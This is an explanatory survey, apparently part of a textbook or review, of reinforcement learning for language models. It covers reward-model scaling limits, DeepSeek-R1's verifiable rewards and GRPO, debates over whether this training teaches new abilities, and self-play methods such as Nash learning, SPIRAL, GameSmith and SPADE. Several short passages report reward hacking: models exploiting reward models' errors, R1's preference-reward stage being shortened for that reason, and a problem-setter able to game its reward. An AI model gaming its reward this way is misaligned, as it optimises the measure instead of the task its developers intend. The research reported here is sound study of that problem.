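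Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the quality of possible replies as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the KL divergence is at most $K$, there are $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

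$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit holds because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot be very selective. The second holds because comparisons give information only about the replies in them, and the best of $n$ random draws improves very slowly as $n$ grows. If $p$ is 0.01 and $M$ is 100,000, the second limit is ln 2,001 = 7.6, and the gain cannot exceed 3.9σ. A divergence above 7.6 does not raise this maximum but gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

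Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gains. The judge was again a model, so the experiment leaves out human errors, such as the labelers' apparent preference for copied sentences. The rule also suggests that much more data would bring only a small improvement, since ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling in the example from 3.9σ to only 4.5σ. A reward from a fixed check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, does not depend on comparisons.

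## DeepSeek-R1: a right answer as the win

A reward model only estimates what people want, and a language model trained with it can learn to exploit its errors. In a board game, the rules determine who has won. Some tasks for a language model have an equally clear result, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run code on prepared tests. The result of this check is a *verifiable reward*, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives verifiable rewards as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

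### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a revised account in *Nature* that September. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict the next token.

Developers usually train such a model to imitate good answers before they begin reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The researchers skipped this step for the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They put each question into a short template describing an assistant that reasons first and then answers, with each part between its own pair of tags.

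The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning. The researchers did not use a reward model here because they had found that language models learn to exploit reward models during large-scale training.

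At each of 10,400 training steps, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. That is slightly more than the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, when the limit doubled and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a number. Accuracy on the 2024 exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or to 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of several answers. The first version of the paper reported 71.0 per cent instead of 77.9, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

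As training went on, the model wrote longer answers, checked its steps more often and tried other approaches. Partway through one equation it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again. Nobody programmed this behaviour, but such passages are weak evidence of how the model reaches its answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when its written reasoning is cut short, and concludes that rewarding only the answer does not ensure that the reasoning affects the answer.

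### The group-relative method

The researchers trained both models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a policy gradient method that DeepSeek had introduced in 2024. For each question it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers.
2. A program checks each answer $i$ and gives it a reward $r_i$.
3. The program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
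4. Each answer gets the advantage
$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$
5. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so a right answer has a larger advantage when right answers are rarer.

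GRPO's baseline is the mean reward for a group of answers to the same question, so a right answer to an easy question gets little credit. Donald Michie's program for noughts and crosses also compared each result with an average, but that average covered past games.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *DAPO* (2025) revises GRPO to discard such groups and draw new ones. With a base model of 32 billion parameters, plain GRPO reached 30 per cent on AIME 2024. Several other changes raised this to 42 per cent, and discarding these groups raised it to 50.

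The full objective also limits how far the policy can move:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and the clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term is a KL penalty, whose weight $\beta$ was only 0.001 for R1-Zero. Every 400 steps the researchers also replaced the reference policy with the latest one, so the model could move far from where it started. This is less risky than it would be with a reward model, because a correct number is still correct when the text around it looks unfamiliar.

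PPO, the method behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a value network, which is usually about as large as the language model. The network's predictions are hard to get right when the model may later retract what it has written. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting, but came close when the researchers tuned it to rely on the final result instead of intermediate estimates.

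### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers trained R1 by alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems each version solved, how often it followed explicit instructions (IF-Eval), and its score on open-ended requests with GPT-4 as the judge (Arena-Hard).

| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | Arena-Hard |
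|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with checks only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with checks and a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of selected answers, including ordinary writing | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

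The first round of imitation made the model easier to use but left it 19 points behind R1-Zero on AIME. Reinforcement learning then recovered 15 of those points. In the last stage, reward models scored helpfulness and safety, which no fixed check can measure. The researchers used these preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking.

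The later stages did not improve reasoning on every test. R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 to 78.8 per cent) and on graduate-level science questions (75.8 to 71.5 per cent).

The training text could have included discussions of the 2024 problems, so the researchers also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its training. It solved 75 per cent, which suggests that memorisation contributed little to its score.

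Newer models have overtaken these 2025 scores, but the method has lasted. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls verifiable rewards the dominant approach to training reasoning models after pre-training, and GRPO the standard algorithm for it.

### What is missing from the board game

Much like AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero learned from its own attempts and received its reward at the end. But a mathematics problem has no opponent that improves along with the learner, so someone has to supply harder problems. Self-play also gives beginners something to learn from, because one player wins a game of Go even when both play at random. A model writing random text could attempt a hard problem millions of times and score zero every time.

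R1-Zero could therefore not start from random weights. Its base model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of their reasoning. As a check, the researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for a version trained to follow instructions. Learning to reason therefore did not require copying a reasoning model, though it probably did require a base model with enough knowledge. DeepSeek's early attempts with two other small models had produced no meaningful improvement.

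A model writing text also has no opponent's replies to predict, since each token is just added to the existing text, but AlphaGo's search method still did not work. The researchers tried a Monte Carlo tree search over parts of an answer and gave it up because there were far more continuations than in chess, and they could not train a value network to judge unfinished solutions well enough.

GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. AlphaGo's policy gradient likewise used only the result of the game, but over far fewer moves. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) puts earlier successes such as Go and StarCraft at 250 to 3,000 actions, compared with more than 10,000 for a long conversation.

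### Reinforcement learning "in name only"

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO is close to supervised learning because its setup assumes that the state is only a record of the model's own tokens and that all tokens share the final reward equally. Under these assumptions, the whole answer amounts to a single action in a bandit problem.

Their derivation starts from the fact that all right answers to a question have the same advantage, $A^+$, and all wrong ones have the same negative advantage, $A^-$. Without the clipping, the KL penalty and some scaling factors, the update direction is

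$$A^{+}\sum_{\text{right}} \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x) \;+\; A^{-}\sum_{\text{wrong}} \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x).$$

Supervised learning makes a given text $y$ more likely, so GRPO amounts to writing answers, sorting them with a checker, imitating the right ones, moving away from the wrong ones, and repeating. Samineni and colleagues call this *filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning*. To test the equivalence, they replaced the calculated advantages with equal weights and trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

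| Method | School maths, 0.5 billion parameters | Countdown, 0.5 billion | School maths, 1.5 billion | Countdown, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Imitate right answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Avoid wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Do both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

Training a model to imitate its right answers and move away from its wrong ones comes close to GRPO, including on school mathematics with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But ordinary supervised learning has no examples to move away from. Weighting a model's own answers this way is itself a policy gradient that rewards a win with +1 and a loss with −1 and has no baseline. The derivation can therefore equally be read as showing that this kind of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning. Imitating only right answers is closer to what "supervised" usually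 means. On Countdown, it scored 18 points below GRPO with the larger model but did better than GRPO with the smaller one.

Equal credit is not unique to language models either. The operator of Michie's matchbox machine also rewarded every move of a won game equally. Samineni and colleagues are right that, for single replies, there is no uncertain environment to plan around and GRPO does not estimate the value of intermediate states. But the model still learns by trial and error from a reward, which meets the usual definition of reinforcement learning.

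*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the claim of equivalence with evidence that the two kinds of training change a model's weights in much the same pattern. Similar patterns do not rule out differences in behaviour, however. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a controlled experiment comparing GRPO with imitating only right answers on the same problems. Imitation improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving.

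They attribute the difference to how each method treats bad steps in right answers. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and an invalid step appears in one right answer and five wrong ones. Imitation copies the step along with the rest of the right answer. Under GRPO, the total push on answers containing the step is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58 = −1.17, so the step becomes less likely. This does not refute Samineni and colleagues, because their closest match to GRPO also uses the wrong answers.

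They also offer a less flattering explanation for R1-Zero's growing answers. In the version of GRPO they analyse, the program divides each answer's advantage by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 loses 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long, so training penalises each token of a long wrong answer less. In their Countdown runs, wrong answers became much longer, while right ones grew only slightly. It is unclear how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answers this explains, since the objective that Guo and colleagues print does not divide by length. R1 also used more tokens to reach right answers on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on simple ones to more than 18,000 on the hardest.

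### Agents that use tools

The assumption about the state fails once a model acts on something outside its own text. An agent that edits files, runs tests or searches the web receives results it did not write. The same action can produce different results on different days, and the state includes files and web pages the agent may not have seen. In a conversation, as Clay and colleagues note, the next state depends on the user's reply, so the user is part of the environment, as the opponent is for a program learning noughts and crosses.

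The agent has to respond to what it finds during such a run, so the run is not a single action chosen in advance. Yet the simplest update hardly changes. The probability of a run is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the outside world's responses. The responses' probabilities do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. The update then makes the agent's own tokens more likely in successful runs and less likely in failed ones. The argument of Samineni and colleagues about credit therefore still applies if every token in a run gets the same advantage.

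Equal credit is a greater handicap here. Suppose an agent's search finds the right document 60 per cent of the time, and the agent answers correctly 90 per cent of the time with the document and 10 per cent of the time without it. Before the search, its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the search succeeds but the agent then answers wrongly, a single baseline for the whole run gives every step, including the good search, an advantage of 0 − 0.58 = −0.58. A value estimate made after the search would give the search 0.9 − 0.58 = +0.32 and the answer 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Temporal-difference learning provides this kind of credit for intermediate states, so the fuller methods of reinforcement learning are useful for training agents.

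R1 could not use search engines or calculators, though Guo and colleagues expected the next version to do so. They had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long. R1 solved 49.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, solved 42.0 per cent.

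### New abilities or existing ones

A second dispute is whether this training teaches a model anything new. Researchers often measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A base model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a pass@256 of more than 99 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 60 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the same problem given enough attempts.

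*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarises the best-known evidence that this usually happens. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models did much better than their base models on the first attempt, but that the base models often caught up when both had many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the likely reason, which is that training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem is wrong. If a model answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 answers will contain a right one.

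Experiments with meaningless rewards made the sceptical view more plausible. Random rewards should teach a model nothing on average, because every kind of answer is equally likely to be rewarded. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also raised its accuracy. But Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

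One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards produced consistent gains on new problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a small gain on another test, LiveMathBench, but the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. It may have learned only the expected answer format.

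Another explanation is clipping, which limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with probability 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 before the clip applies. For a token at 0.9 the limit would be 1.08, which is above 1, so the clip never stops it from rising. Random rewards can thus strengthen what a model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that clipping mainly makes the model more certain. It also notes that researchers had found contamination in only some of the test sets.

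Clay and colleagues found that the choice of training questions matters too. Random rewards helped Qwen when it trained on 100 mathematics problems, but not when it trained on 10,000 varied prompts. Training an OLMo model with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems cut its accuracy on school mathematics from 86 to about 32 per cent. A higher score on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model learned anything from its reward, but these results do not show that correct rewards are useless.

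The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from an experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, who knew all of their small model's training data. They first trained it on single steps of a symbol puzzle, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then gave it problems that were often too long to solve one step at a time within the space allowed, and rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, it solved some of them within 16 attempts by combining several steps into valid shortcuts it had never been shown. GRPO also taught Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to find shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, including one type that the training had never required.

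Clay and colleagues showed how much the result of training depends on the reward. They took one AIME problem that a Qwen model solved 3.9 per cent of the time. Training with a reward for the final answer raised this to 10.2 per cent, while partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2 per cent. But someone had to know the solution to award the partial credit. And when the researchers first trained the model to avoid the right answer, neither reward led it to that answer.

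The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models and found gains both on the first attempt and over 32 attempts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only made existing successes more frequent.

Qu therefore argues that the question has no single answer. If a model already produces complete solutions now and then, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but cannot combine them, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions performed every separate step reliably but still learned nothing, because they never produced a complete solution for the reward to reinforce.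 A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning effective.

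## Language models trained by playing games against themselves

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained without an opponent, but several groups have reintroduced a second player when training language models. One early attempt dealt with human preferences, where there is no fixed way to check who has won.

### Two replies as opponents

RLHF gives each reply a single score, so it cannot represent majority preferences that run in a circle. Suppose again that two thirds of people prefer reply A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If all three replies get equal scores, a policy that always writes A earns as much reward as one that varies its replies, even though two thirds of people prefer C to A.

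Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turn the comparison into a game. Two policies each write a reply to the same prompt. A *preference model* reads both replies and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. With $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the average of this probability, the goal is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

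This is minimax applied to replies. The two players' results always add up to 1, so one can gain only at the other's expense. In the example, the solution is to write each reply a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Against a rival that always writes A, the mixture wins with probability

$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac23\right) = \tfrac12,$$

where the terms in the bracket are for A, B and C. The result is the same against a rival that always writes B or always writes C.

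A small change in the population can also change which reply a score-maximising policy writes. Munos and colleagues imagine three replies and three types of people, each with a firm preference between one pair of replies and no preference between the other pairs. If the types make up 32, 34 and 34 per cent of the population, the score-maximising policy always writes the same reply. If the first type grows to just over a third, the policy switches entirely to another reply. The equilibrium policy writes the three replies with probabilities of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, which change only gradually with the population.

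In practice, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty leaves the game with exactly one equilibrium. They trained models to summarise text, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best results came from playing against a mixture of the current model and its starting version. One model trained this way won 60 per cent of comparisons with an RLHF model, while a model that played only against itself won 49 per cent. Munos and colleagues do not claim that this proves their method is better than RLHF, because the two methods relied on different learned judges.

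### SPIRAL

A preference game lasts one move, and its result is an estimate of what people like. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used longer games with exact results, including noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a three-card deck (jack, queen and king) and can check, bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, players trade goods such as wheat and gold, which they value differently, and each tries to increase the value of what they hold.

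The state is a text description of the game for the player whose turn it is, including earlier moves when cards or values are hidden. An action is a whole reply, made up of some reasoning followed by a move, but only the move affects the game. The reward is 0 until the game ends, then +1, 0 or −1. One model plays both seats, and the prompt tells it which one it is playing. Formally, this is a Markov game like Littman's soccer, except that the players take turns.

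If the model holds the jack in Kuhn poker and the opponent bets, it loses 1 chip by folding and 2 by calling, since the jack cannot win. The model may write out this calculation and fold. If it then loses the game, training makes everything it wrote less likely, including the correct calculation.

Whatever one seat wins, the other loses, so the average reward over both seats is always 0. A single baseline would therefore contain no information about the advantage of moving first. Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline $b$ for each game and seat, and update it after every result $R$:

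$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b.$$

If the first player averages +0.2 and the second −0.2, a win has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the first player and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for the second. A loss has an advantage of −1.2 for the first player and −0.8 for the second.

Without these baselines, training broke down between steps 100 and 200. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and a whole reply might be just the word "bet" in the required box. Its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35 to 12 per cent. Noisy updates, which Liu and colleagues blame, are probably not the full explanation. At the end of the main run, the first seat was winning 62.4 per cent of games, which gives an average reward of about +0.25 if none were draws. Subtracting 0.25 reduces the mean squared advantage by only 6 per cent, though larger imbalances earlier in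 training may have mattered more. The reward also depends only on the moves, so it does not favour written reasoning if short replies win as often.

With the baselines in place, Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, improved its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent without training on any problems from those fields. The table also gives results for models trained to imitate 25,000 winning games by the larger Qwen3-32B.

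| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

For comparison, reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0, and adding the games afterwards brought it to 48.1.

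The choice of opponent made a large difference. After practising Kuhn poker against itself, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.4 on the eight reasoning tests. Practising against a fixed opponent left it below its starting score, at 33.4 with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 29.6 with Mistral Small 3. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's habits, and point out that the win rate against Gemini rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent. The low reasoning scores are better evidence for this conclusion, because a rising win rate would also fit general improvement. The self-play model's win rate against a related Gemini model rose too, from 18 to 47 per cent. Another problem with a strong fixed opponent is that a model that loses every game at first has no success to reinforce.

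### GameSmith and the larger teacher

A model soon stops learning much from three small games. Perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses, and in a later experiment with SPIRAL's games, the share of draws rose from 7 to 25 per cent over 200 steps. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to invent more games.

GPT-5 writes the rules of a new game and the code that determines which moves are legal, what they do and who wins. A fixed program handles the rewards and the hidden information, so faulty game code cannot change how they work. A model from a different family then writes its own code from the same rules, without seeing the first version. If the two versions give different results in any test game, the researchers discard the game. They also discard near-copies of games they already have.

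This produced 26 new games. Together with the three from SPIRAL, that makes 29 families with 336 variants in total. Of these variants, 163 change the rules or the size, for instance by enlarging the board to five by five, and the other 173 change only how the game appears in text.

Training has two stages. In the first, *distillation*, Qwen3-32B plays the games against itself, and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. This raised the smaller model's average score on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. In the second stage, the smaller model plays against itself, which raised its average to 64.9.

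Most of the first gain came from the teacher. Li and colleagues gave the same teacher other material, with the same amount of text for each of the main comparisons:

| What Qwen3-4B-Base learned from | Average of 13 tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 45.5 |
| The teacher's moves in the new games, without its reasoning | 28.8 |
| The teacher's play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| The teacher's solutions to problems other than games | 60.8 |
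| The teacher's play in the new games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Imitating the teacher on ordinary problems accounted for 15.3 of the 17.0 points that distillation added. The new games contributed a further 1.7, and self-play 2.4. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary problems, because they came with known answers and the researchers kept only correct solutions, whereas the games needed no such answers. The games also led to higher scores in mathematics, 45.7 against 40.6, although 43 per cent of the ordinary problems were competition mathematics.

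Training on the new games produced better scores than training on ordinary problems for three of the four models tested. The exception was Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, which scored 53.7 after training on ordinary problems and 47.9 after training on the new games. After training on SPIRAL's three games, it scored 42.7, slightly below its starting score of 43.1.

The second stage also needed a new baseline. With hundreds of variants, a model plays each one only occasionally, so a running average for each variant and seat soon goes out of date. When Li and colleagues used SPIRAL's seat baselines on the new games, self-play raised the score by only 0.2 points. Their replacement combines the results of other recent games of the same variant with a prediction based on the variant's rules and size. If the other games average 0.5 for a seat and the prediction is 0.1, equal weights give a baseline of 0.3,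 and a win gives an advantage of 0.7. At each move the method also subtracts half the estimated value of the position, so a winning move earns less credit when the player was already ahead. If that estimate is 0.4, the advantage falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

The comparison slightly favours self-play, because the self-play scores come from selected checkpoints while the distilled models were tested with their final weights. For Qwen3-4B-Base, however, self-play with the new baseline scored higher than the distilled model at every checkpoint tested.

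### Strategy, format or longer reasoning

A model can do better at a game without learning any strategy, just by making fewer invalid moves. Before SPIRAL's training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 per cent of its noughts-and-crosses games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program that chose moves at random won 24.5 per cent. Games in early self-play lasted 1.69 moves on average, although no player can complete a row before the fifth move, so many games must have ended because the model wrote an illegal or unreadable move.

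Ordinary instruction training corrects much of this. A version of the same model trained to follow instructions won 57.6 per cent of its games against Gemini across the three practice games and three unfamiliar ones, while the SPIRAL model won 59.5 per cent. Self-play also did much less for models that could already follow instructions. The average of the eight test scores that Liu and colleagues list for Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 74.3 to 75.3 after self-play, compared with a rise of 10.5 points for the base model.

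Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach patterns of reasoning that carry over to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 classify 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. By the end of training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions, which makes sense because most mathematics problems do not require them. These figures measure how often a pattern occurs, not whether it leads to the right answer. In their worked example, the "cases" are three parts of one question about the age of the universe. Halfway through training, the model had learned to put each part under its own heading but still got the answer wrong.

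Experiments suggest that a better way of starting an answer can account for a good deal of the gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the trained model's gain on AIME problems. Using the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent.

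*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise attributes most of the gain from short training to format and finds a smaller improvement in reasoning after longer training. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved each at least once in 64 attempts.

But format alone does not explain the results with games. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate the teacher's boxed moves without the reasoning, its score fell to 28.8, because the model then answered immediately in 99.9 per cent of cases. The useful part of the training was the habit of reasoning before answering, which a model can also learn from ordinary problems.

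Memorised test problems do not explain the gains well either. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that an earlier Qwen model could recite parts of MATH-500, one of SPIRAL's tests. But self-play raised the MATH-500 score by only 4.8 points, less than half the average gain, and practice against fixed opponents lowered it.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, ran SPIRAL's published code on the same base model and got mixed results. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, the score fell from 50 to 45 per cent, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6. The fall amounts to only two problems, but the result is still far from the large gain originally reported. On another test, Minerva Math, the score rose from 24.3 to 42.3, close to the original result.

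Feng and colleagues think that rewarding wins alone is the weakness, because it reinforces "King beats Queen" as much as a calculation that would be useful elsewhere. They had GPT-4 grade the reasoning, with $\varphi$ between 0 and 1 for how general it is and $\psi$ between −1 and 1 for whether it develops during the game. The new advantage is

$$A' = A\varphi + 0.2\,\psi.$$

A win with an advantage of 0.8, a $\varphi$ of 0.5 and a $\psi$ of 1 now counts as 0.6. The method reached 60 per cent on AMC-23, but the reward now depends partly on another model's evaluation, which was unnecessary when the reward came only from the exact game result.

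A more direct test is to vary how well the teacher plays. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) trained search programs on four board games by self-play and turned their searches into written explanations. Learning from these explanations raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6. Explanations from a control program that followed fixed rules and did not search raised it to 33.9, about four fifths of the improvement.

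Getting better at games also did not make the models noticeably better at mathematics. With the search programs' explanations, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode raised its win rate on unfamiliar games from 53.7 to 62.7 per cent, while its mathematics score went from 74.9 to 75.0. A Llama model won slightly more games but did slightly worse in mathematics.

GameSmith's models learned to play somewhat better. On 54 variants they had not practised, the distilled model won 39.7 per cent of its best-of-three series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct before self-play and 42.5 per cent afterwards. Both rates are below the 50 per cent that would indicate equal play. A model trained on SPIRAL's games won 33.5 per cent after self-play. It lost a quarter of its grid games by choosing an occupied square or exceeding the length limit, so part of the difference between the two models came from invalid responses rather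 than weaker strategy.

### Models that set their own problems

A second player can also set problems for the first to solve. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model write small coding tasks and then solve them, and running the code shows whether an answer is right. *R-Zero* (2025) starts from two copies of a base model, one to set problems and one to solve them. It has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver makes the same mistake in most attempts, this rewards the mistake.

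The setter needs a different reward from that of an opponent in a zero-sum game. If it gained whenever the solver failed, it could win every time with impossible problems. If it gained whenever the solver succeeded, it would set trivial ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, use a hint to avoid both. One model writes an environment as a short program, such as a word-guessing game with six turns, together with a hint. The same model then tries the task with and without the hint, and the setter's reward is the difference. With invented success rates:

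| Task | Success without hint | Success with hint | Reward for causing failure | Reward for causing success | SPADE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Within reach | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The solver is rewarded for completing the task, and the setter for the difference between the solver's success with and without a hint. As the solver improves, old tasks stop earning the setter a reward, so the setter has to find new ones. However, a large difference does not guarantee a useful lesson. If the task were to guess a random number and the hint were the number itself, the setter would earn nearly the full reward and the solver would learn nothing.

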